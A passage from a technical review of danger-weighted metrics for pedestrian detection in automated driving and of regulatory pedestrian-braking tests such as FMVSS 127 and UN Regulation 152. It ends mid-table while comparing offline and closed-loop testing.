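In *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022) applied reachability to pedestrians in Argoverse 1.1, a collection of street recordings. They found potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector failed, even after a tracker had processed its output. Two networks that performed similarly on ordinary measures differed significantly in how many of these encounters they had.

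The method has a blind spot, which the same research line reported two years later. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, note that a slow car has a small reachable set. A pedestrian right beside it can therefore have a long TTC, although the car may accelerate at any moment. They added a distance weight to correct this:

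κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) ÷ 3

κ_c comes from the reachability-based TTC and κ_d from the distance, both with the parabola that Ceccarelli and Montecchi use. Lyssenko and colleagues also call a pedestrian critical if the TTC is below 1.7 seconds and the distance below 20 metres, which includes the woman and excludes the man. The 1.7 seconds are the time a car needs to brake to a standstill from 30 mph, the speed limit in their data. A braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed, so a detector that finds someone 1.7 seconds ahead still leaves about 0.85 seconds for processing and for the brakes to respond. On a wet road, the reserve is smaller.

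### One score for everything

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine accuracy, danger and delay in a single number between 0 and 1. The year is that of the online version; the group first presented the metric at a conference in 2020. In simplified form, the score for detection is:

S = ½ (MODA + MODP) × f_c × f_t

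MODA is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses plus false positives) to true objects. MODP is the average IoU of the correct boxes, which the group reduces if a box fits a nearby object badly. The time factor f_t falls from 1 to 0 as the detector takes longer to find an object that has entered the danger area. The collision factor f_c depends on the worst undetected object in each image. It is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones, and 0 if somebody would probably die.

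The group demonstrated the effect on a KITTI street scene with nine road users, after raising the speeds so that a collision would follow. The detector found five road users and made no false detections, so precision was 100% and recall 56%. But one of the four it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, and the safety score was 0.

They then tested three detectors on all road users in KITTI recordings and in simulated traffic (mAP is AP averaged over the object categories):

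| Detector | mAP, KITTI | Safety score, KITTI | Recall, simulated motorway | Safety score, simulated motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN is well ahead of YOLOv3 in mAP but has a slightly lower safety score. On the motorway, RRC detected the fewest objects but had the best safety score, because it found the ones that mattered most. On a simulated country road, RRC scored 0.79 with a recall of 14%. The scene had two objects, one so far away that hardly any detector found it. Volk and colleagues divide the scale into five levels and class 0.79 as "very good". They chose these levels without comparing them with collisions, and they state that the score does not guarantee the safety of an automated car.

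Members of the same group have since criticised their own metric. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, point out that detection time and the occurrence of a collision are strongly correlated, so the older score counts the same problem twice. Their new score multiplies each object's criticality C by a severity I. For pedestrians, the severity comes from a statistical model of real crashes, in which the probability of death or serious injury is:

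P = e^z ÷ (1 + e^z), with z = −2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A

V is the car's speed, evidently in km/h, and A is the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h, P is 62% for an eight-year-old, 75% for a 30-year-old and 93% for an 80-year-old. The group converts these to severity scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.74. A detector is therefore penalised less for missing a child than for missing an adult in the same position. This follows from the injury data, but it is awkward in a score for detectors, which already miss children more often.

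To keep good detections from hiding a serious miss, Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply the worst case by 16 and the second worst by 4:

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) ÷ (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here w is criticality times severity for missed objects, and c is criticality. (The paper specifies increasing order for the weights, which would give the factor of 16 to the least dangerous case, but its stated purpose requires decreasing order.) If ten pedestrians all have a criticality of 1 and the detector misses one 30-year-old, the score is 0.66, compared with 0.94 if the factors were equal.

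### How hard the car would have to brake

A weight between 0 and 1 has no physical meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure errors in metres per second and metres per second squared instead, and they use different measures for misses and false positives. For each image with an error, they calculate the constant deceleration the car would need to avoid the object:

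a = Δv² ÷ (2 × (R − Δv × t))

*Δv* is the speed at which the car approaches the object, *R* is the distance, and *t* is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For missed objects, the full calculation also includes the object's own acceleration. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value of *a* while the detector misses the object, capped at 10 metres per second squared. The group calls an MDR below 2 safe and one above 6 imminent.

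In the opening scene, missing the woman gives an MDR of 8.9 and missing the man in that one image gives 1.7. However, the formula does not include sideways distance, so if the detector kept missing the man until the car had almost reached him, his MDR would also rise to 10, even though the car would pass him safely without braking.

For false positives, the group calculates false speed reduction (FSR):

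FSR = duration of the false detection × average deceleration needed to avoid it

In one example, a false object about 20 metres ahead lasted for 19 seconds. The braking needed never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but the FSR reached 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h. The group counts an FSR above 5 metres per second as imminent. FSR therefore measures long, gentle ghost braking as well as sudden stops.

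Despite its name, the FSR cannot be taken literally as the speed a car would lose. The highest FSR in the study is 200 metres per second (720 km/h), which is the maximum deceleration multiplied by 20 seconds, the length of a recording. A real car would have stopped long before then, but the car in the recording keeps driving, so the same demand for braking recurs in every image.

Kaul and colleagues tested three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They evaluated only cars and trucks, so none of the results concern pedestrians. For cars on nuScenes, they were:

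| System | Recall | Missed cars | Sum of MDR | False cars | Sum of FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 70% | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 67% | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 60% | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produces more false cars than AB3DMOT, but its total FSR is a third lower because the false cars disappear sooner or require less braking. BEVFusion has by far the lowest FSR and the highest MDR. The confidence threshold may explain part of this contrast, because the group used 0.1 for all three systems even though the systems assign confidence differently.

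The sum of MDR is less informative for a developer because it ranks the three systems in exactly the same order as ordinary recall, for both cars and trucks on both data sets. MDR may still be useful for finding individual failures, since 32% of the misses with an MDR above 3 had a TTC of more than 4 seconds, and a search by TTC would have overlooked them. FSR, by contrast, is usually high when the TTC is short (rank correlation −0.93).

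All these figures depend on which objects the group considers able to collide with the car. The group uses reachable sets that assume each vehicle can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared. After five seconds, the limit of the calculation, each set extends about 26 metres to either side, so two vehicles more than 50 metres apart sideways can still count as able to collide. By this test, 98% of all missed objects could collide with the car. About 90% of the cars with a critical MDR were more than 1.75 metres to the side of the car's path, and half were more than 20 metres from it.

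A stricter filter, which predicts one path for each vehicle and checks whether the two outlines overlap, reduces the number of critical or imminent misses from 2,946 to 47. It can leave out collisions that would happen if somebody swerved, so neither number is the true count. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a filter that takes lanes into account. They say their scores are suitable for finding failures worth examining, but explicitly not for safety certification.

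They also calculate how hard the car would have to steer to avoid each object. In one recording, a detector missed the car ahead for 38 images and the MDR reached its cap of 10, but a sideways acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared would have been enough to get past. The calculation does not account for whether the neighbouring lane is free.

### Boxes that place people too far away

A detector can also endanger a pedestrian it has found if it places her farther away than she is, because the car then brakes too late. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that the predicted box, as seen from the car, cover the whole object and be no farther away than the object. Ordinary IoU penalises a box one metre too close as much as one a metre too far away.

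Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give the current version of the score, called USC for "uncompromising spatial constraints":

USC = (share of the true box that the predicted box covers in the camera view) × (average distance ratio)

The distance ratio compares the nearest corner and the outermost visible corners of the two boxes. If the woman is 15 metres away and the detector places her at 16 metres with a box covering 90% of her, her USC is about 0.9 × 15/16, or 0.84. A box at 14 metres that covers her completely gets the full score of 1. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the ratio, which would never penalise a box that is too far away. The explanation beside it requires the smaller.)

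USC applies only to objects the detector has found. To include misses and false positives, the group averages it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines AP with the accuracy of the boxes:

NDS-USC = ½ (NDS + mean USC over all object categories)

NDS does not weight misses by danger, so the detector that misses the man and the one that misses the woman would get the same score. It also gives pedestrians no priority. Liao and colleagues argued in 2022 that a car should avoid hitting objects of any kind, and that no kind should count more than another.

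This family of scores has unusually direct evidence behind it. In an earlier study, the group had compared detection scores with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where the detector's output drives the car. The absolute correlations were:

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Mean USC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

USC alone predicts collisions hardly better than NDS, but the two together do much better, which suggests that they measure different causes of collisions. The 2026 summary of the experiment gives neither the number of detectors nor confidence intervals. If there were ten detectors, the 95% interval would be 0.71 to 0.98 for the highest correlation and 0.12 to 0.92 for mAP. The result covers all kinds of road users, so it does not show how well the score predicts collisions with pedestrians.

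Of nine detectors on nuScenes, PGD and BEVFusion do well on ordinary scores but have comparatively weak USC values. Camera-based detectors lose less under USC than under IoU because many of their errors are boxes that are too large or too close.

Liao and colleagues also estimated how many collisions a better score would prevent at a junction. Adding roadside cameras and laser scanners to those of the car raised a related score by 7.5 points. From this, they calculated that collisions would fall from 5.48 to 2.67 a year:

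reduction = 0.8 × (√5.48 ÷ 5) × 7.5 = 2.81

The 0.8 is an assumed correlation, and the 5 is the typical spread of scores between detectors. But √5.48 is how much the number of collisions varies randomly from year to year, which has nothing to do with differences between detectors. Applied to four years of collisions instead of one, the same formula predicts a reduction of only 1.4 a year. The researchers say the estimate relies on strong assumptions and call for tests in closed-loop simulation and in the field.

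### Changes in the planned path

Instead of choosing weights, a tester can ask whether an error changes what the car does. Philion and colleagues proposed such a metric, PKL, in 2020. Kaul and colleagues describe it as a measure of how far the planned path diverges because of detection errors. The tester runs the planning software twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The KL in the name stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

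D = Σ P(x) × ln [P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of a movement x when the planner is given the true objects, and Q(x) is the probability when it is given only the detections. Suppose the planner can only brake or drive on, and it brakes with a probability of 90% when its input includes the woman and 5% when it doesn't. D is then 2.4. If missing the man changes the probability of braking only from 2% to 1%, D is 0.004.

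This approach scores misses and false positives with one formula and accounts for the planner's behavior, such as slowing down near a crossing. But the score is specific to that planner. If the planner reacts too weakly to pedestrians, missing one barely changes the planned path, and the miss appears harmless. A large change in the path can also be safe, for instance if the car moves into another free lane. Kaul and colleagues add that such a score doesn't give an interpretable physical quantity for each error.

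A closed-loop test can record the consequences of detection errors directly. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes simulated drives on 155 routes, each repeated three times. One program steers without information about other road users, and another brakes based on the detector's output. The researchers count how often the car failed to brake when it had to, and how often it started to brake hard without need. These counts correspond closely to the hazards of missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

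The researchers count collisions separately, and only preventable ones. They exclude side and rear impacts, and collisions where the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, with v in metres per second. At 50 km/h, that limit is 2.7 seconds. The woman steps out 1.1 seconds before the car would reach her, so hitting her would not count as preventable, although a car braking at 8 metres per second squared could just stop in time. Most collisions on the routes were not preventable under this definition, and the researchers say the experiment characterises braking behaviour, not driving safety.

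### Training with a safety-adapted loss

Developers can also use danger weights to train a detector. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and the software adjusts the network to reduce it. Many detectors use the focal loss, which pays less attention to objects the network already recognises with confidence. Lyssenko and colleagues changed its exponent in 2024:

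loss = −α × (1 − p)^(2 − κ) × ln(p)

p is the probability the network gives to the correct category, α is a constant, and κ is the weight of the pedestrian, calculated from reachability and distance. With κ = 0, this is the ordinary focal loss. With κ = 1, the loss is larger by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p).

That factor is 10 for a pedestrian the network recognises with a probability of 0.9, but only 1.1 for one it recognises with a probability of 0.1. So the change mostly adds emphasis to people the network already finds, and adds very little to those it almost completely misses.

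The group trained two detectors on nuScenes and compared the results for pedestrians in three zones:

| Detector and loss | Recall, critical | Recall, potentially critical | Recall, non-critical | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ordinary | 88.1% | 79.0% | 44.1% | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet, adapted | 90.6% | 80.3% | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| FCOS, ordinary | 91.8% | 87.9% | 64.9% | 31.6% |
| FCOS, adapted | 95.0% | 87.8% | 64.4% | 32.2% |

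Both detectors found more of the critical pedestrians and slightly fewer of the non-critical ones. But only 159 pedestrians in the test were critical, so RetinaNet found four more of them and FCOS found five more. If the last zone contains all of the roughly 6,400 remaining pedestrians, RetinaNet missed about 50 more of those. That could be a good trade, since most were far away. With so few critical cases, however, a second training run might give a different result, and the group reports no repeated runs.

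Overall, AP at the usual IoU limit of 0.5 fell by only 0.1 points for RetinaNet and 0.2 for FCOS. For pedestrians who appear large in the image, FCOS's AP fell by 2.1 points, more than the "< 1.0%" the group gives for the loss in overall performance.

Weighting by distance alone gave the same recall for critical pedestrians as the full formula, 90.6% for RetinaNet and 95.0% for FCOS. Precision was lower, at 72.1% instead of 77.8% for RetinaNet and 29.1% instead of 32.2% for FCOS. The group concludes that distance can be a reasonable substitute for the full formula, depending on the detector. They left weighting false positives by danger to future work.

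Liao and colleagues used a different loss that gives more weight to the side of an object nearest the car. Fine-tuning with it raised PGD's NDS-USC from 64.2% to 65.4% and improved its ordinary scores. They then added it to SparseDrive, a single network that detects objects and plans the car's path. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. The test compares plans with recorded traffic, so an error in one plan doesn't affect what the car meets next. The figures again cover all road users.

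### Assumptions about braking and movement

A danger weight is correct only if the car and the people around it behave as the formula assumes. Kaul and colleagues class a miss with an MDR between 2 and 4 metres per second squared as moderate. On the slippery road that Feifel and colleagues used to define their foreground zone, a car can brake at only about 3 metres per second squared. A miss that requires braking at 3.5 metres per second squared would therefore end in a collision there, but still count as moderate. Volk and colleagues adjust the braking distance for the weather, but their published tests had no rain or snow.

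The score depends just as much on assumptions about how pedestrians move. Gamerdinger and colleagues give a pedestrian full criticality when the car is within the distance the pedestrian could cover in four seconds, which is 5.6 metres at walking pace. They use a circle because pedestrians can turn in any direction. But a car at 50 km/h cannot stop within 5.6 metres, and for a pedestrian standing still the circle's radius is zero. By contrast, the reachable sets that Kaul and colleagues use make almost every vehicle a threat. Gamerdinger and colleagues accept that no single measure of danger works in all situations, and for other vehicles they use the highest of three measures.

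Most of the scores also treat each image separately. Suppose the woman is 20.0 metres away in one image and 18.6 in the next, and the detector places her at 17.0 and then 18.0 metres. Both positions satisfy the requirement that she not appear farther away than she is. A tracker comparing them could calculate that she is moving away from the car at 10 metres per second, and the car might not brake. Liao and colleagues describe this possibility but do not study it.

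### Averages and acceptance limits

Weighting makes a dangerous miss count for more, but an average can still hide it. Volk and colleagues give an image a score of 0 if the detector misses somebody who would probably die. In a recording of 300 images where every other image scores 0.90, that image lowers the average only to 0.897. A sum can hide a dangerous miss too, because one miss with an MDR of 10, which is an emergency, adds as much to the total as ten misses with an MDR of 1, which are not emergencies.

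In the tests by Kaul and colleagues, the worst miss reached the cap of 10 for every system on both data sets, so the worst case alone could not distinguish the systems. Counting the misses above a fixed level, which the group also does, is more informative as long as the filter removes objects the car cannot hit.

None of these metrics comes with a limit on how many dangerous misses are acceptable. Volk and colleagues use five levels and Kaul and colleagues use four to describe how serious an event or a result is, but neither group says how often it may occur. Liao and colleagues define a requirement that is pass or fail for each object, but they do not say what share of objects may fail. A developer would have to take such a limit from a safety target for the whole car, as for an ordinary miss rate.

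Critical cases are also rare, which makes a strict limit on their miss rate hard to check. In the pedestrian test by Lyssenko and colleagues, 159 people, or 2.1%, were critical cases. Even if a detector found all 159, its true miss rate for critical pedestrians could be as high as 1.9%, at 95% confidence.

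## What must a car prove to regulators and test bodies?

Unlike the danger-weighted metrics, official vehicle tests have a pass mark, but it applies to the whole car. Testers drive the car towards a dummy on a closed track and record whether the car hits it and, in some tests, at what speed. They do not measure the detector's miss rate, so a car could pass even if its detector missed the dummy in many images, provided the car braked in time.

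### The American standard

In May 2024 the United States adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires every new vehicle of up to 4,536 kg to brake automatically for pedestrians and for vehicles ahead (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*). Under a voluntary commitment from 2016, carmakers had already fitted emergency braking to about 90% of the light vehicles they built in 2022. But that commitment covered only low speeds, and NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 40 km/h.

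The pedestrian tests use an adult and a child dummy:

| What the dummy does | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight; darkness with low beam; darkness with high beam |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult runs across from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Daylight; darkness with low beam; darkness with high beam |
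| Adult walks away in the car's path at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Daylight; darkness with low beam; darkness with high beam |

"Darkness" means at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. The car passes only if it does not touch the dummy. Outside the tests, its pedestrian braking must work at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h, and the car must warn the driver of a malfunction, including a blocked sensor.

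Two further tests check for ghost braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate on the road in one test and between two parked cars in the other. It fails if the system adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more to the car's deceleration. Neither test includes a pedestrian, so a car could pass both and still brake hard for everybody waiting at the kerb.

### No contact and no second attempt

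Carmakers asked NHTSA to relax the rule by allowing contact at up to 10 km/h and by letting a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA (2024) refused both requests in a November amendment that clarified some details and corrected an error in the test with the hidden child.

NHTSA argued that carmakers could meet the no-contact requirement because one car it had tested already could, even though that car was not designed for the rule and cost less than the average new car. The agency also has the legal power to set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, replied that a requirement isn't practicable just because a car can pass some of the time. In tests with a vehicle ahead, only one car had managed every speed and scenario, and even it failed some runs in the hardest condition.

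The Alliance also pointed to variation in timing. In NHTSA's research with three cars at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time. If a car braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop just short of the dummy, braking 0.15 seconds later makes it hit the dummy at about 19 km/h. Such a car would still have failed with the 10 km/h allowance. The only way to prevent this is for the car to brake earlier than necessary in most runs.

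To brake earlier, the car must act before it is clear that the pedestrian will step into its path. At 60 km/h and the same deceleration, the car has to start braking 1.04 seconds before it would reach the dummy. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the dummy is walking towards a point in front of the middle of the bonnet, the dummy is still 0.55 metres outside the car's path when braking starts. The running adult dummy is 1.4 metres outside it. Real pedestrians often stop at such a distance and let the car pass, but the dummy never does, and the ghost-braking tests don't check how the car responds to somebody who stops.

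The older brake standard, FMVSS 135, allows several attempts for some requirements, but NHTSA considers those tests different in kind from pedestrian detection tests. The agency also set no upper limit on how many times it may test a car.

### The 2029 deadline

The rule gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 and small ones a year longer. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) covers the subsequent dispute until April 2026, when an extension had only been announced. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* continues the account to November.

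| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | NHTSA adopts the standard |
| November 2024 | NHTSA amends it but keeps the no-contact requirement |
| 17 January 2025 | The Alliance asks a federal appeals court to review the standard |
| 28 February 2025 | The court puts the case on hold at the government's request |
| 23 March 2026 | The government tells the court that it is preparing a two-year extension |
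| 24 November 2026 | NHTSA proposes 1 September 2031 as the new date for major manufacturers |

The extension is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days from its official publication to comment. The legal deadline therefore remains September 2029 as of December 2026. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, which carries a Reuters report, confirms that the lawsuit is still pending.

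NHTSA bases the proposal on preliminary tests of model-year 2025 cars, which had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but it gives no figures. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, NHTSA had cited the speed of progress as a reason for the 2029 date. It pointed to tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024. Because these tests used a vehicle as the target, they are weak evidence of how well cars avoid pedestrians in the dark.

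The date matters so much to manufacturers because they can't sell a car that doesn't meet the standard. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, quotes the agency's concern that the present timeline could keep cars off the market. The Alliance welcomed the proposal but also wants the requirements changed, arguing that the current ones would make cars brake erratically. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for the rule, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA is asking for evidence on both disputed points, whether carmakers can comply and how dangerous unexpected braking is.

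### UN Regulation 152

Europe, Japan and many other countries use UN Regulation No. 152. In the European Union, all new cars have had to brake automatically for pedestrians since July 2026. Under the UN system, an approval authority must accept a type of car before its maker can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards.

In the UN pedestrian test, a child dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h in daylight. Under the later versions of the regulation, a passenger car must avoid the dummy at up to 40 km/h when fully loaded and up to 42 km/h when lightly loaded. Above those speeds, it only has to slow down. From 60 km/h, it is allowed to hit the dummy at 35 km/h. Under the injury model in *EPSM*, the danger score described earlier, a 30-year-old hit at that speed has a 37% chance of death or serious injury.

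This tolerance lets the car brake later. To slow from 60 to 35 km/h at 8 metres per second squared, it can start braking 0.69 seconds before it would reach the dummy, instead of the 1.04 seconds that a full stop requires. When braking starts, the dummy is about 5 centimetres from the path of the same 1.8-metre-wide car, instead of 55. Because the UN regulation accepts harder impacts, a car can meet it with much less prediction of where the pedestrian will go.

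The regulation includes no test in darkness. A car may perform worse outside the listed conditions, but its system must not switch itself off or drastically change its strategy there. Manufacturers must also show the approval authority how they avoid unnecessary braking.

The regulation's "robustness" clause covers repeated runs, not fog, dirt or different kinds of people. Testers run each scenario (one set-up at one speed with one load) twice. If one run fails, they may repeat it once, and the car passes the scenario if two runs succeed. At most 10% of all the pedestrian runs may fail. The testers and the manufacturer must analyse the cause of every failure and add the analysis to the test report. If the set-up did not cause the failure, the testers may try other speeds.

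Suppose testers use three speeds and two loads, which makes six scenarios, and run each scenario twice, for twelve runs in total. If the car fails one run, a thirteenth is added, and the failure rate is one in 13, or 7.7%. A second failure would raise the rate to two in 14, or 14%, which is over the limit, so the car can fail only one run.

### Euro NCAP and China

Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that gives new cars star ratings, so a poor result doesn't keep a car off the market. Its pedestrian tests cover more situations than either regulation, including people who cross while the car is turning or stand behind it while it reverses. Some tests take place at night. Cars earn points at each test speed, and at higher speeds they can earn some for slowing down even if they still hit the dummy. The 2026 protocols also reward systems that still work when testers change the standard set-up.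 Because the score combines results from different scenarios, good results in easy ones can make up for a collision in a hard one.

China's 2021 standard, GB/T 39901, is voluntary and covers braking for other vehicles. In 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory successor that adds pedestrians and people on two-wheelers and is planned to apply from 2028. Like the others, it is based on how the car performs on the track.

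### How much a passed run proves

The calculation behind the 300 million hours of driving also works for a short series of track tests. If a car passes n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all passed | 1 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 59 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible failure rate | 95% | 78% | 35% | 22% | 5% | 1% |

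A car that passes a single run could still have almost any failure rate. After a UN test with one failure in 13 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 32%. These limits assume that the runs are independent and that all the speeds are equally hard. Runs on the same afternoon with the same car and dummy have much in common, so they show even less about other cars of the model or other pedestrians. In the earlier example of a self-driving car, the safety target allowed one failure in ten million dangerous encounters, a rate too low for any track test to confirm.

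Short tests can still filter out bad cars. The next table compares three rules for a car that faces six scenarios and has the same failure rate in each. The first rule requires the car to pass a single run of every scenario. The second, which the carmakers suggested, requires five successes in seven runs of every scenario. The third is the UN rule.

| True failure rate per run | One run each, no failure | Five of seven each | UN rule |
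|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 74% | 98% | 86% |
| 10% | 53% | 86% | 62% |
| 30% | 12% | 7% | 6% |

All three rules reject most cars that fail in 30% of runs. They differ on cars that fail less often, and the carmakers' proposal is by far the most lenient. A car that hits the dummy in 10% of runs would pass under that proposal 86% of the time.

The table also shows why manufacturers find the American rule hard to plan for. A car that fails 1% of runs will probably pass six, but it has a 45% chance of at least one collision in 60. NHTSA can choose any speed in the range and repeat tests as often as it likes, so a manufacturer needs a failure rate well below what a short test series could demonstrate.

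### Darkness and headlights

The best published data on repeated night runs come from eleven model-year 2020 cars. Testers drove them in 2020 under NHTSA's supervision, and Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, published the results in 2023. The cars approached an adult dummy at 40 km/h while it crossed from either side, stood in front of the car or walked away from it. Hsu counted how often the car gave a collision warning, as a sign that it had detected the dummy, and did not report whether it braked. Adding up the published counts for all the cars gives:

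| Light | Runs | Runs without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 190 | 16 (8%) |
| Night, high beam | 191 | 32 (17%) |
| Night, low beam | 152 | 50 (33%) |

The differences between cars were larger than those between lighting conditions. Two cars warned in every run, one in 54 runs and the other in 55. Car 8 warned in all 18 daytime runs and in none of the 11 with low beam. Car 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian, but it warned in all six daytime runs in which the dummy stood or walked ahead of it. Car 5 warned of every crossing pedestrian but missed many of the others. A test with a single scenario would have ranked Car 4 above or below Car 5 depending on which scenario the testers picked.

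Hsu used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, to check whether each car treated crossing and non-crossing pedestrians alike. With low beam, only car 5 treated them significantly differently. Car 8 counts as consistent under this test because it missed every pedestrian, so consistency here doesn't show that a car is safe. The samples are also so small that car 3, which warned in three of six low-beam runs with a crossing dummy, could have a true warning rate anywhere from 12% to 88%.

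A warning can also come too late to help. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared has to start braking at a TTC of at least 0.69 seconds to stop in time. With low beam, car 11 warned of crossing pedestrians at 0.18 seconds on average (2 metres from the dummy) when they came from the near side and at 0.06 seconds (0.7 metres) from the far side. These runs still count as successful detections. Hsu concludes that the cars took longer to detect pedestrians who were not crossing, because the average times for them are higher. If the times are TTCs, as the paper states, higher values mean earlier warnings and the conclusion should be reversed.

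Public training data may be part of the problem. Three of the eight pedestrian data sets that Hsu reviewed contained night images, and none recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam. A developer using these data sets could not have checked low-beam and high-beam performance separately, and FMVSS 127 now tests both.

These cars are six years old, and PAEB has improved since. NHTSA's preliminary results for 2025 models suggest that low light remains difficult, but without published run counts it is unclear how much the gap has narrowed.

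### Reflective clothing

In January 2025, the IIHS published a test that official procedures would not have included. Testers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark. They varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothing, which included a reflective jacket and clothes with reflective strips like those road workers wear.

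The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester avoided it in all but one. The CR-V did not slow down for the dummy with reflective strips. Some systems may therefore miss people who wear such strips to be more visible to drivers. One possible reason is that bright strips on a dark body break up the human outline the detector has learned, but a track test of the whole car can't confirm this.

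Three models are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the Forester's result shows that 2023 technology could handle the clothing. Passing a test with a dummy in ordinary clothes would have been poor evidence that the other two cars protect a road worker at night.

### For and against judging the outcome

NHTSA's outcome test requires only that a car not touch the dummy. It does not prescribe when or how hard the car must brake, so a manufacturer may use cameras, radar or any other technology. The test also covers the whole chain from sensor to brakes. SMIRK's simulated collision with the running woman would fail a no-contact test, even though it would count as a success in a detection score because SMIRK detected her.

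Outcome tests are also easier to repeat and compare. US law requires safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", and there is little room to dispute whether a car hit a dummy. Detection scores depend on the matching rules, the confidence threshold and which people the tester excludes, and a manufacturer could choose all three to its own advantage.

The main objection is to what the tests leave out. NHTSA calls its test conditions idealised and says that a standard cannot efficiently test the variability of real roads. The owner's manuals of Hsu's eleven cars warn that the systems may not detect people who carry luggage, use an umbrella, sit in a wheelchair, walk in a group or are less than a metre tall. None of the American pedestrian tests includes any of these cases, so a car could pass every test and still have all of these weaknesses.

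The tests for ghost braking, which is braking when there is no hazard, are even narrower and use only a steel plate and two parked cars. According to Land Line, truck drivers have reported automatic braking for the shadows of bridges and for guardrails on bends. Trucks have different systems from cars, but these tests would not reveal either fault in any vehicle.

Manufacturers also know the scenarios years in advance. When far more cars pass an IIHS test from one model year to the next, manufacturers may have improved their systems in general or tuned them to that test, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Testing situations that manufacturers did not expect would help. FMVSS 127 partly allows this by letting NHTSA choose any speed within the range, but it does not let the agency choose the dummy's clothes.

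## Do better detection scores mean fewer people hit?

Manufacturers rarely publish detection scores for the cars they sell, so outsiders cannot check whether cars with better detectors hit fewer people. The existing evidence is indirect, and the most controlled evidence comes from simulators.

### Recordings and closed-loop tests

Offline testing runs a network on stored images and compares its output with the correct answer. In a closed-loop test, the output controls the car and so affects the next image.

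In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks both offline and in a closed loop. The networks steer a car from camera images and do not detect pedestrians. They generated 90 simulated scenarios with different roads, weather and surroundings. A network passed offline if its average steering error was under 2.5 degrees. It passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the middle of the lane.

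| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
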